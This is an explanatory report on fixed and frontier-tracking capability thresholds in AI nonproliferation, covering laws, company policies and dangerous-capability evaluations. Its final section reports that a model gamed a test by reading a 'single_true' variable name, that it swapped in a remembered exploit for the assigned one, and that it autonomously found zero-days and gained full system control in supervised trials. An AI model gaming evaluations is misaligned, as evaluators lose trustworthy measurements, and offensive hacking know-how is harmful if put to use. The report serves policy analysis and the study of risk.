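# Fixed and frontier-tracking thresholds in AI nonproliferation

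## What are the two ways to draw the line in AI nonproliferation?

AI nonproliferation is policy that aims to limit how many actors can obtain a dangerous AI capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and the worry is similar. An AI system good enough at biology or hacking could help a small group do harm that once only a state could do. Any such policy needs a line between the systems it restricts and the systems it leaves alone. A fixed threshold stays at one level of danger, however far AI advances. A frontier-tracking threshold moves up with the best systems (the frontier) and serves only to limit how many actors have them. The two may cover the same systems on the day a government adopts them. The systems they cover then increasingly differ, because AI improves fast and some developers give their systems away.

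### Models, weights and open release

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that set how much each operation counts. A new model produces gibberish until developers train it, feeding in vast quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. For the most advanced models, training takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule that the Commerce Department has since rescinded. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model without repeating the training.

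Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Regulators like compute as a proxy for capability because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out, developers usually know the figure before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The proxy is rough because better methods get more capability out of the same compute over time, so increasingly capable models fall below any fixed FLOP threshold.

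With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and customers send questions over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it, including by removing the safeguards.

The difference between closed and open-weight models matters most when something goes wrong. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Microsoft could not do the same in April 2024, when its researchers published the weights of the language model WizardLM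 2 without running a required test for toxic output. They deleted the weights within hours, but several people had already downloaded them and uploaded them again on other pages, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Once a model has been downloaded, its developer has no central way to see who is running it or what they have changed, and cannot recall it. Developers can try to embed watermarks in a model's output, or fingerprints that tie an altered copy to its source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that both are harder to maintain once the weights are public, and in any case neither deletes a copy. Theft has the same effect as publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that a terrorist organisation with stolen weights could gain permanent access to all the model's capabilities, and that a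 single leak would be hard to contain.

### What each design counts as failure

A fixed regime sets a hazard level, the capability at which a model can help cause severe harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the examples of helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The regime fails the first time any unauthorised actor obtains a model at that level, whether by downloading published weights, stealing closed ones or training a model from scratch. This is true however good the best models are by then, because a more capable model elsewhere doesn't make smallpox less deadly. Because published weights are so hard to control, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes the option of preventing anyone from training such models.

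A frontier-tracking regime fails when the leaders lose their lead. The leaders may be a country, a group of allies or a few companies, depending on who writes the policy. Everyone else may reach any level of capability, including one that alarmed experts two years earlier, as long as the leaders are well ahead by then.

Toner draws the same distinction, between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets", and puts terrorist use of AI for bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure firmly under fixed capability. A terrorist needs a model that is good enough for the job, which need not be the best one.

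Either regime can fail while the other holds. If technical obstacles stop the leading companies just short of the hazard level and everyone else catches up, the frontier-tracking regime has failed because the lead is gone, but the fixed one holds because nobody has the dangerous capability. The fixed regime fails if the leaders race ahead and the rest follow them past the hazard level, even if the lead remains intact. Because AI is advancing so fast, this second outcome is the more pressing worry.

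A rule that states a specific number can still be meant to track the frontier. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a proxy for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take the most advanced models to be a set that changes over time. On their reading, regulators would have to keep updating the number as the frontier moves.

### Three forms of the moving line

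The simplest way to track the frontier is a rule covering models near the largest training run, which Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator would note the largest model in existence. Any model trained during that period would face extra reporting duties if it used at least a tenth as much training compute as that model. The rule would cover the models whose abilities are hardest to predict, those at or beyond the frontier. It would also keep the regulator's workload steadier than a fixed threshold would. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028, when it reaches 165 (with a 90% interval of 103 to 306), while the frontier-connected rule covers 14 to 16 new models each year.

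A frontier-tracking threshold keeps the number of covered models steady by dropping older ones. The compute behind frontier models has been growing four to five times a year, and at that pace the model trained with the most compute today will fall below a tenth of the record in about 17 to 20 months. The rule then stops applying to new models of that size, whatever they can do. Kumar and Manning say the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends in part on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Distance from the frontier can also be measured in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold but acknowledges problems with temporal thresholds in general.

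Export controls that preserve a lead target the gap between countries. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the older American approach to key technologies as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan judged that too little for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, which AI training uses in large numbers, and called for "as large of a lead as possible". That policy is much more aggressive, but it still measures success by distance from a competitor and sets no level that the competitor must never reach. Toner thinks chip controls are far better suited to preserving a lead than to holding a fixed line. Governments have some hope of limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips, but very little of stopping somebody from assembling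 eight in a basement.

The remaining form exempts anything no stronger than existing open models. Under the 2025 diffusion framework, exporters needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security excused closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody has an incentive to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free to download. That reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes, but published weights needed no licence at any level, so whoever published the strongest open model would also move the line for everyone else's closed ones. That publisher could easily be a developer outside American control. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

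### An example with invented numbers

On a hypothetical test of dangerous skill, a score of 60 marks the hazard level. The best closed model's score starts at 50 and rises by 20 points a year. The best open model always scores 20 points lower. A frontier-tracking rule covers any model within 10 points of the best closed one.

| Month | Best closed model | Best open model | Lowest score the 10-point rule covers |
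|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 12 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 18 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 30 | 100 | 80 | 90 |

The closed frontier crosses the hazard level at month 6, and open models cross it at month 18. The twelve months in between are the crossing lag. A fixed regime has failed by month 18 at the latest, because anyone can then download a 60-point model. It could fail as early as month 6 if a thief copies the closed model. A policy of preserving a lead, by contrast, is fully succeeding at both month 18 and month 30, because the leaders are 20 points ahead on both dates.

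The best model scores 70 at month 12, and after that the 10-point rule no longer covers 60-point models. Open models are still at 50 then and need another six months to reach the hazard level of 60. During those six months, a company could publish a 60-point model from its archive without breaking the rule, making the dangerous capability public sooner than open models would have. If the rule only requires reports and never restricts release, this gap matters less, but the regulator still stops receiving reports on 60-point models just as more developers become able to build them. The rule never covers the open models because they are always 20 points behind the best model.

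An exemption tied to open models works better here because it does not hasten the spread of strong models. At month 12 the best open model scores 50, so a closed model that scores 60 still needs a licence. The closed model becomes exempt at month 18, when an equally strong model is already free to download. The exemption cannot delay the release of open models, however.

The gap in the 10-point rule depends on three quantities: the distance *L* in points between the closed frontier and the best open model, the width *w* of the band that the rule covers, and the frontier's yearly gain *g*. When *w* is smaller than *L*, the rule stops covering a model at the hazard level (*L* − *w*)/*g* years before open models reach that level. Here the gap is (20 − 10)/20, or half a year. Widening the band to 20 points would remove it, and so would a rule covering every model within twelve months of the frontier,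 since the frontier gains 20 points in that time. But wider bands cover more models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a band of half an order of magnitude covers 6 to 8 new models a year, and a band of one and a half orders of magnitude covers 20 to 24.

The crossing lag, the time between closed and open models reaching a threshold, is *L*/*g*, where *L* is the gap in points and *g* is the frontier's gain in points per year. The lag therefore shrinks if the frontier speeds up while the gap in points stays the same. With a steady gap of 20 points, open models would arrive twelve months after the closed frontier if it gained 20 points a year, but only six months after if it gained 40.

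The general pattern holds even though real progress is not linear and no single test captures danger. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) derives it from the falling cost of training, without any open release. In the paper's model, a large investor is the first to attain "Capability X", a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it, by which time the large investor has moved well beyond X. Publishing the weights shortens this sequence by giving the model to people who could never have paid to train it.

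Because the numbers are invented, they don't show how long the lag really is, or whether a lead protects anyone once weaker models are dangerous. Toner treats the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what is coming and can fix vulnerable software or stockpile protective equipment, so a year would be much more useful than a few months. For hacking skills, Hedlin cites a British government estimate from July 2026 of four to seven months. At month 30 in the example, the leaders have a 100-point model, and everyone else can have one that scores 80, well past the hazard level. The lead still helps defenders if the stronger model can find and fix the software flaws that the weaker one would exploit. It may help less in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat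 weaker one.

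## Which laws, proposals and company policies use a fixed line, and which a moving one?

Most AI rules now in force use a fixed line, usually an amount of training compute, but almost all of them let someone move it. Some let a regulator change the number, and some company policies allow weaker safeguards after a competitor's release. A fixed line can therefore end up tracking the frontier, depending on who may move it and for what reasons.

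| Instrument | Where the line is | Who can move it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a proxy for the abilities of the most advanced models | European Commission, up or down | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature, up or down | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature, up or down | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |
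| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ operations or the best open-weight model, whichever is higher | Commerce Department, up or down; anyone who publishes a stronger open model, up only | Rescinded |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Dangerous uses and behaviours, for governments to define | Governments, by agreement | An appeal with a deadline of the end of 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level ability across many tasks, or any of six "precursor" traits | Congress | Introduced in September 2026; not passed |
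| Amodei's waiting period | A significant gain in capability | Rises with each new model | Proposed in November 2026; Anthropic is trying a shorter version |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Named dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, which may relax safeguards if a rival does | Company policy, version of April 2025 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Named dangerous capabilities, with any delay dependent on Anthropic's lead | Anthropic | Company policy, revised in February 2026 |

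### Laws that set a compute number

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed number with a moving definition. Under Article 51 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them, though a developer can contest this. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models, but crossing the threshold does not make it illegal to publish a model's weights.

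The Commission can change the number without a new law through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The text of Article 51 at ai-act-law.eu requires a change when the threshold needs one to "reflect the state of the art", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a regulator worried about that ability would lower the number. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more developers exceed the threshold, and a regulator who wants to cover only the leaders would raise it. The Act allows either change, though the phrase "state of the art" favours raising the number.

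Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a threshold that dates from 2023, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing anything (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). An update has become more pressing since 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

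California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, both set their compute line at 10²⁶ operations. The number comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. SB 53 requires developers of models above the line to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. From 2027 a state agency must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

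Neither state law stops anyone from publishing a model's weights. Both are transparency laws, and the fixed number determines only who must be transparent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) supports such laws but argues that AI is now accelerating too fast for transparency to be enough.

The US Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further, because it restricted where a model could go. Its licence requirement for closed weights covered exports to every country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so its effective threshold was the compute number or the best open model, whichever was higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security could change the number through a formal process, but it could not control which open models developers published.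 *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a critique of the rule, objects that excluding open weights left most open development outside export controls. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

The United States already had a policy of not restricting open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, reported to the president on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This policy sets no threshold until the government decides one is needed, and by then thousands of copies of the models that prompted the decision may already have been downloaded.

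### How many models a fixed number covers

Kumar and Manning's forecast of April 2025 also shows how much difference it would make to raise a fixed compute number.

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI and work down to individual models. They estimate that the total grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, from the historical record, and 3.4, from a more detailed forecast based on growth in the number of chips, their efficiency and the share of them that developers use for AI. They give the forecast three times the weight of the historical figure. They assume that 40% of the compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

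Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run used about 90% of the training compute, and each smaller size class used about a tenth as much as the one above it. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would use between 5% and 50% of the year's total. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

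| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column stays flat because the growth in total compute cancels out. Suppose the largest run uses 16% of the year's training compute, which is about the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale. If model sizes are spread evenly on the same scale, the average model in the top class is about 0.39 times the size of the largest, or 6.2% of the year's total. Since the whole class uses 90% of the total, it contains 0.9/0.062, or about 15 models. If many companies were competing at the largest scale, so that the largest run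 used only 5% of the year's compute, the same calculation would give about 46 models.

Raising a fixed threshold gives a regulator only temporary relief. In the median forecast, 77 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 and 81 exceed 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, so a tenfold increase delays the growth in covered models by about two years. If every model in the forecast came under the Act, the EU's 36 evaluators would have roughly two models each at the end of 2026 and between four and five each by 2028. Some models will not come under it because their developers never offer them in Europe. However, companies that substantially modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own, and Kumar and Manning do not count them.

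The forecast has passed only weak tests. All the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fall inside its 90% intervals, but Kumar and Manning had fitted the model to data that include those years. The forecast also puts 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that the research group Epoch AI found, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest run to match the actual figure. Their data come from Epoch's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller and less famous ones, so the forecast's medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

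Counts from 2026 do not settle the matter. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in May, while another page from the same company gives 12 notable models in April. Epoch had already counted about 30 a year earlier, so neither figure can be complete and current unless developers had almost stopped training such models. If the true total were just over 30, it would have to rise by about 20 by the end of the year to reach the bottom of the forecast range. That is possible, since Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the line within months. Any count is partly guesswork because developers often keep the training compute of their leading closed models secret.

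### Proposals to ban, and a proposal to wait

Several proposals would draw the line at what a model can do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and signed by more than 200 prominent people, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they will never allow. The organisers' examples include AI that helps to build weapons of mass destruction and systems that copy themselves without human control. Such lines do not rise with the frontier. Nor can a model get under them just because better algorithms reduce the compute it needs, as it can with a compute threshold. But the signatories left governments to choose the lines and define them precisely. With weeks left before the deadline, the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of an agreed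 ban. Amodei (2026) welcomes these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets a fixed threshold. According to its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The threshold is fixed because human ability barely changes from one year to the next. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and individuals who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison.

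A ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, since a developer could get within one step of building it without breaking the law. The bill therefore sets a second, lower line. It would ban any system with a "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill, points out that it would be illegal to develop, deploy, fund or possess a system with even one of these traits.

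Today's best models may already be over that lower line. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, as Reason argues, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. The word "greatly" leaves some room for dispute, though "automate" leaves much less. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with the research, and a court might or might not call that great acceleration. Whenever lawmakers adopt a fixed threshold after the frontier has passed it, the law has to take models away from people who already have them, including everyone with a copy of an open-weight model.

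Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the same process with a moving line. His November 2026 proposal would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The full wording appears in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The rule puts no level of capability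 off limits. After the wait, the developer may use the model freely, and the next significant advance starts a new wait. Amodei would add a fixed element by letting the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period restricts what a developer does with its own model, so it would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities only indirectly, by slowing the frontier. Forecasts suggest a modest effect. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence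 would arrive about four months later. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so the two results do not independently confirm each other. The effect is small, they argue, because researchers can keep using the previous system while the new one waits, and the previous one is only slightly worse. That reason doesn't depend on the details of the forecasting model, and it applies to any rule that restricts only the newest system.

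Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026). Häggström's essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the offer as hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock estimate that 14 days would result in a delay of 37 days. The wording doesn't specify whose frontier counts. If it means the industry's, a strong Anthropic model that arrived just after a better one from a competitor would need no wait.

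The comparison point matters just as much in a law. Suppose a law requires a wait for any model that scores at least 10 points higher than the one before. A developer whose models improve by 4 points at a time would never have to wait, however capable its models became. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait. The third 4-point improvement would then bring the total to 12 and trigger a wait. The proposal would also exempt models below a fixed capability level, so that harmless systems never have to wait.

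### Company policies and the marginal-risk argument

The leading AI companies have their own policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without special protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This threshold is fully fixed, because later models from other companies are not part of the comparison. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model.

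OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. A model could therefore need weaker safeguards next year than it does today, even if its abilities stay the same, because of what a competitor released.

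Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its contribution to the total risk would be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government for regulation. The February 2026 revision made the policy depend much more on competitors. Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models whenever the required safeguards were not ready, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It now promises only to delay if it believes that the danger is serious and that it has a significant lead. Anthropic could therefore treat two equally dangerous models differently, depending on how close its nearest rival was.

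Anthropic can still choose to hold back without a binding rule. In November 2026 it said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on safeguards, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article attributes Anthropic's adoption of 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, to competitive pressure.

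The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, makes the case for judging open models this way, and NTIA used the same approach that year. Suppose an open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a toxin is already free to download. A company with an equally capable closed model gains little safety by refusing to answer questions about toxins, because a determined attacker will use the open one. The refusals also hinder students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

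That argument is sound for a single release if the comparison is honest. But when companies use it repeatedly, small increases in risk add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the hazard level on the hypothetical danger test is 60, and the best model available without safeguards scores 50. A company releases a model that scores 54 and correctly points out that 4 points make little difference. Another company then compares its 58-point model with the 54-point one and reaches the same conclusion, and the next release scores 62. Each company has added only a small risk, but the public now has a model above the hazard level without anyone having decided that it should.

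The standard is also easier to loosen than to tighten again. If a competitor withdraws a closed model or repairs its safeguards, the excuse for matching it disappears. But if another company has already published open weights because the closed model was available, those weights stay public. The Diffusion Rule's exemption was safer in this respect because it compared closed models only with open-weight ones, whose availability is permanent.

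OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the competitor keeps two companies that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other. The stricter one may relax its safeguards until they are just above the other's, but the other is not then allowed to go lower. The rule offers less protection when the competitor has made no such promise. If the competitor releases an open-weight model whose users can remove its safeguards, OpenAI could remain more protective with very weak safeguards. The remaining protection is OpenAI's own judgement about whether relaxing would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

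A more reliable remedy is to leave other AI models out of the comparison, as OpenAI does by measuring capability against the tools available in 2021. California's SB 53 similarly does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public can already find in substantially similar form, provided the information is available from a source, such as a textbook, that is not an AI model of the same general kind. Anyone can still get around this condition by posting a model's answers on an ordinary website.

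## When is an AI capability judged dangerous, and how is that measured?

Setting a fixed threshold requires defining a dangerous capability and testing whether a particular model has it. The leading AI companies have written definitions for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and automated AI research. The definitions describe the effects a model could have in the world, but most of the tests measure something easier to measure, such as answers to exam questions. This mismatch is worst in biology, because nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot could build a biological weapon. For cyberattack, by contrast, testers can let the model attack real software in a laboratory.

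### How developers define the hazard level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or gravely injured, or $1 billion in damage, so a model could meet that threshold well before it could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

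OpenAI sets two levels in each area, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats, where novices are people with a basic technical background in a relevant field. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run laboratory equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

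Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain weapons of catastrophic potential and deploy them. The higher one covers models that could replace one of the world's few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Because of small differences in wording, a model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but not through spreading it, might cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's lower one.

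OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

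The thresholds for AI research concern speed, because faster research would bring all the other dangers sooner. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if, compared with 2024, its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model crosses Anthropic's line if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before comes close to that description. But Anthropic makes the judgement itself, and it compares the pace with a period when AI contributed little to the research.

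Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Government testers face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It expresses some of its results as comparisons, such as how much more likely a non-expert is to succeed with a model than with the internet alone.

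### Knowledge tests

The best-known biology exam for AI models is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio published in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes it as 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists. Each question sets out a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model must pick every true statement and no false one, so random guessing would succeed only once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

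By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). SecureBio's 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%.

A high score doesn't show that a model can help anyone make a weapon. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, which is much less than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Scores are also not always comparable. For example, Beam's developers used only the 107 questions without images from a 279-question version, on which experts averaged 21.1%.

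OpenAI uses the virology questions as one of four indicators for its High level. It reasons that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how normally learned by doing the work). It bases the threshold for each test on expert performance, usually the 80th percentile.

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's bar | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
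|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra cleared three of the four bars, but it cleared the tacit knowledge bar only if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts them that way to get an upper limit, since a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it. The upper limit is the safer guide for an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals.

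The thresholds are conventions. Outscoring four-fifths of experts on a written test has no known relation to a novice's chances of making a pathogen, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies may change its conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the four tests because they may now be too easy for models.

### Agent tasks

An agent task gives the model tools and a job to finish. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote scripts for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The scripts at first contained errors, such as wrong names for plastic plates, but the model fixed them after seeing the error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA. A model can therefore direct a useful molecular biology procedure through a robot. The experiments do not show whether it could choose a dangerous design, obtain the materials or fix an experiment that fails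 for biological reasons.

OpenAI tests for the Critical level in biology with prediction tasks, such as forecasting which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves. Astra fell below the threshold on all four current tasks. OpenAI finds these thresholds hard to set and relies partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Models can also find clues to the answers in the tests themselves. In one test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would. Some versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because a variable name in the test software contained "single_true".

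The evidence is much stronger in cybersecurity, where the agent task can be the dangerous act itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. That score may overstate its skill, since the flaws were public and may have been in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days.

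OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system with strong defences, supervising for safety but giving no advice. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

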